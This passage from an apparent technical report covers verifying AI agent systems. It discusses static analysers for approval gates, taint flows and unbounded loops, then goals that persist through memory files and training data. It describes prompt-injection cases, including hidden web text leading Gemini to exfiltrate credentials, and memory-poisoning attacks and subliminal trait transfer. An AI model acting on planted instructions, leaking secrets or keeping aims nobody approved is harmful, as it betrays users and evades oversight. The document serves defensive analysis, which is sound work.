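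Their analyser, APSIS, therefore records facts about behaviour alongside the graph, such as which inputs a step requires, how a shared variable merges concurrent writes, and which steps are meant only to coordinate others. Its twelve detectors are logical rules over these facts, and when a rule matches, APSIS identifies the step or connection responsible. Chen and colleagues tested it on 135 faulty workflows from six frameworks, each paired with its repaired version. APSIS caught 84 per cent of the faulty workflows, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. With only its structural rules, it caught 50 per cent.

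Three language models given the same task caught between 77 and 88 per cent of the bugs, but they also reported faults in about half to two-thirds of the repaired versions, which is too many false alarms for routine checking. The benchmark favours static analysis somewhat, because Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that leave a trace in the workflow as written. The 84 per cent is therefore weak evidence about faults that appear only when a model makes an unexpected choice.

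APSIS also found 36 new bugs in 21 public repositories. Maintainers have fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. In one project, the workflow returned its final revision without passing it through the reviewer. This real program had the same fault as the purchasing system, although its unreviewed action was only returning a result.

None of the twelve detectors checks whether every path to a consequential action passes through a human step. One flags a coordinating step that has its own tools, and another flags human approval steps in the wrong order, such as an approval that comes before any agent has produced something to approve. An analyst could add the missing check by defining one new relation, "reaches without passing a human step", much as APSIS already defines "reaches".

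### Following untrusted and secret data

A company may also want to know what kinds of data can reach an action. The analyst labels the places where data enters, for example "untrusted" for web pages and "secret" for a customer list, and lets the labels spread along the data edges. If a node *v* starts with the set of labels *S*(*v*), its full set *L*(*v*) is *S*(*v*) plus every label on any node with a data edge to *v*. The program applies this rule to all the nodes repeatedly until nothing changes. It always stops, because it only adds labels and can make at most *n* × *k* additions, where *n* is the number of nodes and *k* is the number of kinds of label.

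In the earlier example of ResearchAgent and OpsAgent, an "untrusted" label on web search would spread as far as the email tool. Tracing the connections separately from each source would reveal the same path, but labels also show which kinds of data can meet at a node, which the rules on combinations depend on.

Labels tend to spread too far. Every member of a strongly connected component gets the same labels, and an agent forms such a group with any tool that it sends arguments to and gets results from. If two agents both read and write the same session store, they and their tools belong to one group. If any member then reads a web page, the whole group is labelled untrusted, so the labels no longer distinguish its members. Developers can limit the spread with a component that removes labels, for example by reducing a web page to a number. The certificate must then assume that this component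 works, and even a number can influence what an agent does next.

Wang and colleagues use propagation to look for prompts that can influence sensitive tools. AgentFlow reports a risk when three conditions hold:

- the prompt has a path to an agent along data edges;
- the agent has a path to the sensitive tool along control edges;
- the agent can pass arguments directly to that tool.

It flagged 238 of the 5,399 projects (4.4 per cent), with 4,357 separate findings. In 129 of the projects, the tool could send something outside the system. In 74 it had access to files, in 42 it ran database queries, and in 41 it executed commands or code. Some projects were in more than one group.

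Not all 238 projects are confirmed cases. The 73 per cent precision from the manual check can't be converted into a number of confirmed projects, because one project can produce many reports. Wang and colleagues suggest running the suspicious paths in a later step to see whether an attack would succeed.

The search also needs changes before it can test for ungated actions. Approval policies are nodes on the control path, so the published formula still counts a tool as reachable, and AgentFlow can report it, even if every call to it requires approval. Deleting the approval nodes before searching would leave only ungated tools reachable. The sources are limited to prompts and instructions, so an analyst concerned about text from web pages would have to add the search tool as a source.

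### Guards inside a tool

AgentSecGraph, the analyser behind Cui's scan, starts with the code inside a tool, which AgentFlow leaves out. It traces backwards from each sensitive operation, such as a line that runs a shell command, to find inputs that an agent could influence.

Cui gives the example of three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code replaces the input with a constant, so the agent cannot influence what runs. The third uses the agent's input but has an allowlist that may restrict it. An analyser that recorded only that each tool runs commands would treat all three alike.

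AgentSecGraph builds a small graph for each operation, recording where its input comes from, what kind of effect it has, and any guards in the code, such as an allowlist, a path restriction or an authentication check. Finding a guard doesn't establish that it works, so the links have tentative names like *may_guard*, and an analyst should count a guard as a gate only after checking that every path to the operation passes through it.

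AgentSecGraph's scan found possible guards for 13 per cent of its candidate operations. It traced inputs to a source for 84 per cent of file writes, but for only 11 per cent of calls to external tools and 2 per cent of browser actions. A certificate would most need information about tool calls and browser actions, because they are important ways for an agent to affect the outside world, but the scan provides the least information about them.

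Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 could not justifiably be called vulnerabilities given the programs' protections or intended use. The cases were not a random sample, so they give no general rate, but they are a reason not to count every path to a sensitive operation as a flaw. In nine further cases, AgentSecGraph's graphs kept 91 per cent of the relevant context, compared with 20 per cent for a bare record of the operation. This comparison measures how much each format records, so the more detailed format was likely to score higher.

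### Dangerous combinations

Some security rules restrict combinations of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and get the agent to send the private data out.

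Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a similar approach. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

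Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The gate test checks whether that approval covers every route to a reply.

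A diagram accompanying the rule labels any two of the properties "safe". That may be reasonable for the worst consequences of prompt injection, but having only two of the properties doesn't show that an agent is bounded. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may be able to delete files or place orders without seeing private data. An agent with no untrusted inputs can also do damage by mistake, as the Cursor agent did.

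A more basic objection is that two components can together have all three properties, even though the rule forbids either from having all three alone. Suppose that ResearchAgent can read the web, while OpsAgent has a customer list and the email tool. ResearchAgent has one of the properties and OpsAgent has the other two, so each complies with the rule. But ResearchAgent can pass an instruction from a web page to OpsAgent in the handoff message, and OpsAgent can then email the list. Wang and colleagues similarly note that individually legitimate tools can form an unsafe chain.

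Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. The instructions led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a separate browser subagent.

An analyst can fix this by applying the rule after the labels have spread, marking every external action that both "untrusted" and "secret" can reach through any number of components. The labels should also spread along control edges, because starting another component is one way to influence it. In the example, both labels reach the email tool, so the system fails the check. The analyst should also trace labels across sessions, rather than apply the rule to each session separately, because a shared store can carry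 an instruction from one session into the next.

A system can also track data while it runs, which avoids flagging flows that never happen. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence that separates trusted control flow from untrusted data. Before the system reads any untrusted text, one model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A second model extracts details from the untrusted text, such as an address, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any call that would break a policy, such as sending a private file to an address from a web page. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The protection depends on someone writing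 suitable policies for each tool.

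## Finding loops and checking that something stops them

Agents work by repetition, so a loop in the graph is not necessarily a defect. Even an agent with a single tool forms a loop with it, so a check that rejected every loop would reject nearly every agent. The analyst has to establish whether each loop has an effective bound, which is a limit that applies to the whole loop and that nothing in the loop can change.

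In most agents, the model's output ends the loop. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a run in the OpenAI Agents SDK finishes when the model produces text of the required type and no tool calls. This condition doesn't limit the number of turns, because the model may keep producing output that doesn't meet it. As with the planner and queue, a low average number of turns doesn't set a maximum. A model that fails on a malformed document will probably fail on it again, and an attacker can write a document to cause these repeated failures.

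A loop that only the model can end passes Agentproof's exit checks, and none of the other checks from Xavier and colleagues tests whether a loop has a limit. IAL-Scan, which Hou and colleagues released in July 2026, does test for this. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a feedback path that can keep triggering costly actions, or keep enlarging stored state, without an effective bound. A loop can be infinite in this sense even if some of its runs end.

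### A loop that runs while the model requests tools

Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with code from an open-source project called bisheng. The project has a special function for calling models from the company Moonshot, which works like this:

- The function sends the conversation to the model and reads the "finish reason", a label that comes back with the output and gives the reason the model stopped writing.
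- If the model has requested a web search, the function adds the request and a reply to the conversation.
- If the finish reason is "tool_calls", or there is none, the function starts again with the longer conversation.

The code sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit, so the outer loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools. The *break* statement exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in one message. If the model's first request is for a tool other than web search, the code exits the inner loop without adding a reply, and the outer loop sends the same conversation again.

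Each pass through the loop costs more than the last because the conversation keeps growing. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model rereads everything, it will read about five million tokens of accumulated text over 100 passes. Raising the limit on passes therefore raises the maximum cost more than proportionally.

### From source code to a report

IAL-Scan first reduces a project's Python files to a list of facts, which Hou and colleagues call an intermediate representation. The facts cover execution units (such as functions, agents and workflows), controllers that decide whether to continue, calls to models and tools, updates to stored state, limits, and exits. The vocabulary is the same for all eight frameworks that IAL-Scan supports, so a conditional edge in LangGraph and an ordinary *while* loop both become controllers. In bisheng's function, IAL-Scan records a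 costly model call, a growing list of messages, an exit, and a controller that depends on the finish reason, but it finds no limit.

The analyser then links these facts into a loop dependence graph. Some edges show ordinary execution, and others show steps the framework performs, such as running a tool or moving to the next stage of a workflow. Feedback edges mark where execution goes back, which may be the end of a loop, a recursive call, a retry after an error, or an agent that another agent starts again as a tool. The analyser records limits as attributes of the controllers.

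IAL-Scan next searches for strongly connected components. It leaves exits out of this search because they describe how repetition might stop rather than how it happens. It keeps each component in which execution can loop, provided that a run can reach it and it contains agent activity, costly calls or growing state. It discards loops that match familiar harmless patterns, such as reading a long list of results page by page.

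For each remaining group, IAL-Scan finds the controlling condition and classifies what determines it: fixed program logic, the model's output, a tool's result, external state, an error, or a mix of these. Bisheng's loop depends on the model's output.

The bound coverage check tests whether a limit applies to the loop's controller, to the scope it runs in, or to the path it controls. A limit that merely appears nearby doesn't count. Suppose a writer agent may take 20 turns on a draft, and an evaluator agent sends the draft back whenever it is dissatisfied. The 20-turn limit covers each visit to the writer but not the number of visits, so IAL-Scan would treat the outer loop as uncovered. It would also treat a loop as uncovered if its limit were disabled or the loop could bypass it.

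IAL-Scan counts a loop as covered if it has a limit that the tool can verify in the code, that the framework supplies by default, or whose value depends on configuration. A certificate should record the last two kinds as assumptions, since a framework upgrade or an edited settings file could change those limits.

Finally, a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.5, filters the ambiguous cases. It receives the relevant code for one candidate and may suggest a reason to drop it, for example that the loop has a firm limit or occurs only in test code. IAL-Scan accepts the suggestion only if the code supports it, and the language model can't add reports of its own.

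### Unbounded loops in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, about 33 million lines of code. The static stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 per cent. They confirmed the failures by reading the code, without triggering them in a running program.

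The six incorrect reports all concerned real loops whose limits IAL-Scan had missed, such as a step counter outside the loop or a default of three iterations. These errors waste a reviewer's time but wouldn't lead anyone to certify an unbounded system.

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
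| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start processing again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries top the list, and they are easy to overlook because developers write them to make a program more reliable. In a project called LiteRAG, a planner requests a plan from a model and tries to parse the response. If parsing fails, the code ignores the error and repeats the request. If a later step rejects the plan, the code resets the variable that records success and repeats the request. If the model kept producing malformed plans, the planner would keep running and adding charges indefinitely.

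NVIDIA's published design for a virtual assistant has the same flaw. It calls a model inside a loop with no end condition of its own. If the output is empty, the code adds a message telling the model to give a real answer and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries.

Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up large model bills or tie up a model service. Nineteen could exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and five could exhaust an outside tool's usage allowance.

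### How much depends on the language model

Hou and colleagues removed one part of IAL-Scan at a time and reran it on the 264 projects.

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IAL-Scan | 340 | 74 | 68 |
| Without framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 |
| Without the test for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 |
| Without the bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 |
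| Without the language model | 340 | 340 | 68 |

Without framework models, IAL-Scan produces almost four times as many reports and still misses seven of the failures. Removing the bound check has a surprisingly small effect, adding only 25 candidates, while the language model discards 266. So although bound coverage is the method's central idea, the language model seems to decide most of the cases where a loop might be harmless.

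Those judgements vary between runs. In three identical runs, the static stages produced the same 340 candidates, but the final reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, the number fell to 41.

A filter like this makes sense for scanning thousands of projects. Someone certifying a single system doesn't need it, because 340 candidates in 264 projects is about 1.3 each, few enough for a person to read. Even with the test for agent activity switched off, the average is only five or six.

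Language models did less well on their own. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 50 of the 68 failures and produced 140 reports when asked to examine each whole project. GPT-5.5 found 23 and produced 183 reports when given the files one at a time. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the set of 68 contains only failures that IAL-Scan had found. Codex also reached its three-minute limit or an error limit on 75 projects, and GPT-5.5 received at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file.

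### Loops that IAL-Scan may have missed

To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers checked 239 places that only the two language-model methods had reported, and found that seven were real. If there were no others, IAL-Scan detected 68 of 75 failures, or about 91 per cent. But this count leaves out any loop that all three methods missed, and the check covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. Hou and colleagues report no such check on the other 6,285. At least 47 projects therefore contain an unbounded loop, and a project without a report may still have one.

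The candidates that the language model discarded are another source of doubt. The second run produced 73 reports, and 64 were confirmed failures. At most six of the other nine can be errors already identified in the first run, so at least three were candidates that the first run had discarded. The paper counts these as false alarms but doesn't say whether anyone reviewed them.

When IAL-Scan can't determine the target of a call, it records this but draws no precise edge, so a loop that passes through that call may be missing from the graph. In this respect it under-approximates what an agent might do, although Hou and colleagues describe it as over-approximating. Leaving out these edges keeps false alarms down in a bug finder, but a certificate would need them.

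### A quantity that falls on every pass

For a single system, an analyst can go beyond searching for unbounded loops and prove that a loop ends. The proof requires a whole-number quantity, called a ranking function, that falls by at least one on every pass. A pass can begin only if at least one unit remains, and nothing on the path may add any. If the quantity starts at *N*, the loop can make at most *N* passes, whatever the model writes.

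The length of the queue from the first section doesn't work as a ranking function because a run removes one job and may add several. An allowance of 50 starts, held by the queue and never refilled, would work. Each planner run takes at most ten minutes and costs at most a dollar, so the pair could run for at most 500 minutes and spend at most $50. Jobs still waiting when the allowance ran out would not be done.

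The falling quantity can also be the money or time remaining. A spending cap limits the number of passes only if every pass costs some minimum amount. If a provider doesn't charge for failed requests, a loop can retry them forever without spending any of its budget. A program that checks the remaining budget before each call can also overspend by the cost of the last call, or of several calls if it makes them in parallel. A deadline enforced from outside the loop stops it however it behaves, but limits the number of passes only if each takes some minimum time.

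A strongly connected component can contain several loops, and the quantity has to fall on every one. The analyst can test this much as they tested a gate, by deleting the step that does the counting and searching for strongly connected components again. If one remains, execution can loop without passing the counter. For example, an agent might count its tool calls but go straight back to the model after a parsing error. The counter would then not change during the kind of retry that LiteRAG performs.

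No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, so a loop may stop even if the analyst can't find a falling quantity in it. But the analyst then has no basis for certifying the loop, and in practice the easiest remedy is to add a counter.

### Nested limits multiply

In the example of the writer and the evaluator, if the writer can make at most 20 model calls per visit but nothing limits the number of visits, its total number of calls is unbounded. If the evaluator can send it work at most ten times in total, the writer can make at most 10 × 20 = 200 calls. If the software that contacts the model makes up to three attempts at each call, the maximum is 200 × 3 = 600 attempts. With a one-minute timeout on each attempt, the writer alone could run for ten hours, even though each limit looks modest.

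Although the inner counter goes back to 20 on every visit, the rule that nothing may raise the falling quantity still holds if the analyst treats the two counters as a pair and compares the outer one first. Going from (7 visits left, 0 calls left) to (6 visits left, 20 calls left) then counts as a fall. The inner limit must also be fixed in advance, because a certificate has to state a maximum number of calls as well as show that the system stops. If a model could choose a new inner limit on each visit, the system would still stop eventually, because there are only ten visits, but nobody could state that maximum beforehand.

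People tend to leave out the factor for retries because another layer of software often handles them. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, for instance, adds automatic retries to LangGraph workflows and lets developers set a retry policy for individual steps. A limit of "three attempts" gives 600, but "three retries" usually means one attempt and three more, which gives 800. If a second layer also makes three attempts, the 600 becomes 1,800.

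Tool calls need to be counted separately from model turns. TanStack's *maxIterations*, the documentation for a limit in a TypeScript library, notes that the limit counts model turns and that one turn can produce many parallel tool calls. If each of the writer's 200 turns can make up to five tool calls, the system can make up to 1,000. TanStack recommends that developers who need to limit tool calls add a separate check before each one.

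The limits don't multiply if every level draws on a single allowance. If the writer, the evaluator and all their retries share 100 attempts, the maximum is 100, however deeply the loops are nested. But one faulty component can use up the allowance and leave none for the others.

### Keeping the counter out of reach

A counter bounds a loop only if the components in the loop can't reset it. In the graph, the only permission these components may have to write to the counter is for the single operation that uses up a unit, and they may not have permission to start another component that resets it.

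This condition can easily fail in LangGraph. The steps in a workflow share a state made up of named slots, and LangChain's *Graph API overview* explains that a step can write to any slot, including ones outside its declared inputs. The guide's sample state has a slot for a retry count. An update to that slot replaces the old value, so any step could set the count back to zero. Developers can attach a rule that merges old and new values, for example by adding them, but the framework also has a command that bypasses such rules. Another kind of slot resets whenever a paused run resumes.

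These features have legitimate uses, such as LangChain's example of a retry counter that has to be cleared between attempts. Clearing it is reasonable if something else limits the number of attempts. The outermost loop has no other limit, so its counter should be kept outside the shared state, in the software that runs the workflow.

Even there, new input may restart the count. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lets developers build the loop from Claude Code into their own programs. If a message is waiting when a turn reaches its limit on tool use, the SDK starts a new turn for that message and resets the count, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. This is sensible when a person is typing the messages. But if an agent's own output can produce the next message, the limit applies only to each message, and the loop as a whole has no limit.

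A loop can continue past its limit if a program catches the error that marks the end of an allowance and calls the agent again. The analyst should therefore trace what happens after a limit takes effect, since the error handler may be part of the loop.

### Limits in current frameworks

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps in one run | 25 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model turns in one run | 10 |
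| Claude Agent SDK | Turns that use tools | No limit |
| Claude Agent SDK | Spending in dollars | No limit |

The LangGraph figure comes from LangChain's guide to the JavaScript version. The OpenAI figure comes from Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the SDK's documentation, and may not hold for every version. CrewAI and the older LangChain agents also cap iterations, and AutoGen has termination conditions. An analyst should read the value from the installed version.

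These limits are hard to compare because they count different units. In OpenAI's SDK, a turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. The count continues when one agent hands over to another within a run, so two agents passing a job back and forth will still reach the limit. In LangGraph, a super-step is one round of execution, in which any number of steps can run in parallel. Steps that run one after another take a super-step each, so an agent that alternates between a model step and a tool step completes about 12 cycles before it reaches a limit of 25.

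LangGraph's limit also doesn't count repetitions within a step. The looping code in NVIDIA's assistant has the form of a LangGraph step, and if it runs as one, the model could return a thousand empty outputs while the super-step count stayed the same. This may help explain why LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 confirmed failures despite having a default limit. Hou and colleagues don't say how the default applied in each case, and some of the 23 may stop after 25 super-steps.

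The spending limit in the Claude Agent SDK is off by default, although Anthropic calls a budget "a good default for production agents". It covers more than a turn limit would because, according to Anthropic, spending by subagents counts towards the total. Once the total reaches the cap, recent versions start no new subagents and stop any running in the background. This is close to the single shared allowance described above.

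Developers have reasons to loosen these limits. LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds its limit. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked LangChain's forum how to stop an agent earlier, because the error seemed to discard the agent's partial answer. LangChain advises developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to check for an infinite loop, and those with complex workflows to raise it, giving 1,000 as an example. A limit of 1,000 still bounds the run, but it can be costly when it multiplies with other limits.

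The limit a developer sets may not be the one that applies. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* documents code that rejects any limit below 25 and falls back on another setting or the default. A developer who asked for a limit of ten super-steps would get a limit of at least 25.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets wherever feedback can arise, apply those budgets to the whole path, and warn developers at compile time about loops that no budget covers. This would make the analyst's work much easier, since the limits would be outside the developer's code and would cover the same paths that the framework creates.

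### Harm within the limit

A loop that is certain to stop can still do a lot of damage first. If each of the writer's 200 calls could send one email, the bound would permit 200 emails, and for payments even two passes may be too many. Retries make this worse in LangGraph, where a step that fails partway runs again from the beginning and repeats any outside effects it has already had. LangChain advises developers to write steps that can safely run twice. Multiplying the bound on passes by the number of actions per pass still gives a maximum number of actions, but the gate test covers whether someone must approve them.

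Some loops driven by a person have no bound and arguably need none. For example, a chat program waits for a message, runs an agent and waits again for as long as the user keeps typing. Hou and colleagues don't count such loops as failures. A certificate can give a limit for each message and state the assumption that only a person can send messages.

IAL-Scan looks for runaway cost, and it excludes loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code. The paper also reports limited support for schedulers that developers write themselves and for stopping rules that depend on outside state, so IAL-Scan might well miss the planner and queue. It doesn't look for lasting aims either. The state it tracks is mostly text that accumulates and makes later calls more expensive, whereas a short note telling tomorrow's run to continue today's work would add almost nothing to the cost.

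## Memory and goals that outlast a task

A goal can persist from one run to the next through saved notes, even if no single run contains a loop. Suppose a timer starts a planner every morning to watch suppliers' prices. The planner reads a file of notes, searches the web, emails a summary to the company's buyer, adds to the notes and stops. In a graph of steps like Agentproof's, this task is a straight line from "read notes" to "write notes", and every run has a limit on time and money. But if Monday's planner writes "this supplier may drop its price again, so keep asking", Tuesday's planner can read that note, act on it and write it again for Wednesday's.

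### Unrolling three runs

The analyst can make this path visible by drawing a separate copy of each component for every run, which programmers call unrolling. The second run adds four arrows:

- notes 1 → planner 2, because the planner reads what the first run left;
- planner 2 → notes 2, because it writes to the file;
- planner 2 → email 2, because it sends a summary;
- notes 1 → notes 2, because the file keeps whatever nobody deletes.

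The first and third runs have the same arrows with different numbers. Two paths now lead from the first planner to the third email. In planner 1 → notes 1 → planner 2 → notes 2 → planner 3 → email 3, the second planner passes the aim on. In planner 1 → notes 1 → notes 2 → planner 3 → email 3, the second planner ignores the line, which stays in the file until the third planner reads it. Someone who watched only the second planner's behaviour would see nothing unusual on this second path.

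The unrolled graph has no loops, because no arrow leads back to an earlier run. Merging the copies from different runs creates a loop between the planner and the notes. An analyst who draws a persistent store as a single node, as AgentFlow does for session stores, finds this loop immediately. The loop is missing from the graph if the analyst leaves stores out, or draws yesterday's notes as an input and today's as a separate output.

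Two runs are enough to show that one planner can influence the next, and the third shows that the influence can continue. More stores may require more runs. If every run has the same graph and only *m* stores carry anything between runs, unrolling *m* + 1 runs reveals every possible influence, because the shortest path between two components never visits the same store twice.

### Five connections behind a persistent aim

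Loops through storage are common and mostly harmless. A program that remembers its user's preferred language may have one. For a system to keep pursuing an aim that it has stored for itself, with no person renewing it, five connections have to be in place:

- a store that outlives the task;
- a planner that reads the store;
- a route by which the planner's output reaches the store;
- a trigger that starts a new run without a fresh human request;
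- a path from the planner to an action.

The price watcher has all five, with the timer as its trigger and the email as its action.

This list is a reconstruction from several sources, not a published criterion. Four of the connections correspond to the write, store, retrieve and execute phases of memory attacks described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The trigger comes from the analysis of loops. Without a trigger, a stored aim stays inactive until somebody starts the system again.

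The list leaves out aims that developers fix in a prompt. A planner with a timer and a prompt telling it to keep costs low could pursue that aim for years without writing anything down. But a person chose that aim and can find it in the prompt, whereas a write route lets the system keep an aim that nobody chose. Even when all five connections are present, the graph shows only that the system could keep such an aim.

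### Which connection to cut

Removing any one of the five connections breaks the path, but some cuts cost much more than others.

| Connection | How to remove it | What the price watcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Delete the notes after each run | Comparisons with earlier prices, and unfinished work |
| Reading | Keep the notes for people only | Any use of its own records |
| Writing | Let only people edit the notes | Learning from its own experience |
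| Trigger | Have a person start every run | Unattended operation |
| Action | Have a person send every email | Speed, and some of the labour it was meant to save |

Removing the trigger does little to stop an instruction that an attacker has planted in the notes, because it can still take effect when someone starts a run for another purpose. Having a person send the emails stops the planner from acting alone, but the aim remains in the notes. The person also sees only one email at a time, and each may look reasonable.

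The write route is usually the best place to cut. Once the arrows from planner to notes are gone, the first planner has no path to the second, so nothing it concluded can carry over. The system can still run unattended and use notes that people maintain. But if it discovers that a supplier lists prices without tax, it will have to rediscover this every morning until someone adds it to the file. A less drastic compromise is to restrict what the planner can write, for instance to dated prices in a fixed format.

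The analyst can check the cut by deleting the arrow and searching again for a path from planner 1 to planner 2. Another path may remain through a separate component that summarises each run and saves the summary. The outside world can also act as a store. If the planner can email suppliers, it could ask one to send a weekly reminder of the aim, and each reminder would bring the aim back into the system.

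Drexler reaches a similar design from a different concern, that AI systems might collude. He considers it natural to apply fixed, memory-free copies of a system to separate problems, so that each copy makes a single decision without knowing the history. He lists repeated decisions, with actions that all participants can observe, among the conditions that make collusion easier. A notes file that every component can read and write moves a system towards those conditions.

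### Queues, files, prompts and weights

Developers may not think of some persistent stores, such as queues, as memory. A queue supplies two of the five connections because it both holds a job and starts the run that performs it.

Files are probably the most familiar kind of persistent memory. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' persistent files, describes systems that record project context, user preferences and behavioural rules for future sessions. If an agent loads those rules at the start of every session, then writing them is in effect editing its own prompt. An aim recorded this way can reach later sessions particularly directly, because the agent receives it as an instruction without having to search for it.

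In a library of learned skills, one procedure can indirectly shape later ones, even if the agent eventually deletes the original. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a procedure that an agent reuses can become part of the evidence from which it learns its next skill.

A model's weights become a memory store when a system's output is added to the training data for the model's next version. Nobody can read a goal stored in weights as they could read one in a notes file, and removing it may require returning to an earlier version of the model.

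AgentFlow covers these stores unevenly. When Wang and colleagues used it to inventory 100 projects, it listed 784 agents but only 37 memory states. Many of those agents may have no memory, but the count could also miss files that agents edit through ordinary tools, since AgentFlow doesn't analyse what happens inside tools. Its data-flow edges never lead into a model, so it can't represent training, and an analyst would have to add that path by hand.

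### Instructions carried between sessions

Several research groups have tested how reliably agents carry instructions from one session to another. One paper, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), studied attacks in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. It examined whether the assistant stored the memory, later retrieved it, and then let it influence the conversation. Assistants using GPT-5.5 stored false memories up to 99.8 per cent of the time, and those using Kimi-K2.6 did so up to 95 per cent of the time. After retrieving a false memory, assistants took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. This second rate counts only cases in which retrieval worked, so multiplying it by the storage rate would overstate the attack's overall success.

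*Bad Memory* found the first stage much harder to attack. Across two agent systems and four models, outside content rarely caused an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. But an instruction already planted in those files could influence the agent's behaviour and persist across sessions. The kind of store may explain the difference, since a personal assistant is supposed to note facts about its user, while a coding agent has less reason to rewrite its rules after reading outside content. The graph has the same write arrow in both cases. A low success rate is less reassuring for memory than for a single action, because one successful write can affect many later runs.

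Routine memory management doesn't reliably remove such entries. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack on the step in which an agent updates its long-term memory. Malicious instructions survived truncation, summarising and relevance ranking often enough that none of these was a dependable defence, and the agent could still seem useful on normal tasks. Later updates can also renew the planted text, as when the second planner copies the line about the supplier.

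A planted memory entry can also work after lying dormant. In Trojan Hippo, an attack described in *PerMIT* (2026), a single untrusted tool call plants an entry that becomes active only in a later session. An entry does not have to look like an instruction. The attack in *MemoryGraft* (2025) used ordinary documentation to plant records of supposedly successful past work. The agent retrieved these records as examples when it was given a similar task, and its behaviour kept drifting until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory store.

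Most of this evidence concerns aims that attackers planted. It shows that memory can carry an aim, but gives little indication of how often agents write open-ended aims for themselves. *PerMIT* notes that shared state can contaminate other users' sessions even without an attacker. In the studies of assistants, the later conversation generally begins when a user returns, so those systems may lack a trigger for pursuing an aim unattended.

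*Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory entry came from, keeping untrusted data separate from instructions, and checking any tool call influenced by retrieved memory. The record of origin would allow data labelled "untrusted" to keep that label when it is stored.

### Training data as memory

In automated AI research, one model may generate the data that trains its successor. This creates a path from the first model, through the data, to the second model's weights. A developer can inspect the data for unwanted content, but a trait may pass through data that appear unrelated to it.

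Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. They used number sequences, computer code and written reasoning to transmit animal preferences and misaligned behaviour. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with numbers, which works as follows:

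- The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a prompt telling it that it loves wolves.
- The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of numbers, with no mention of wolves in the task.
- A filter removes badly formatted answers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
- A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on those sequences.
- The researchers ask the student neutral questions, such as its favourite animal, and compare it with a student whose teacher had no special trait.

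The replication confirmed the effect and extended it to actors and politicians. In one case with Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him named him in about 78 per cent. The number data gave little sign of a teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

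The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred, including those whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs and tigers. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less information about the trait, but transfer was stronger with one-digit numbers than with three-digit ones. A fixed format can limit what a planner tells its successor through a notes file. These results suggest that it gives much less protection when the successor trains on the data.

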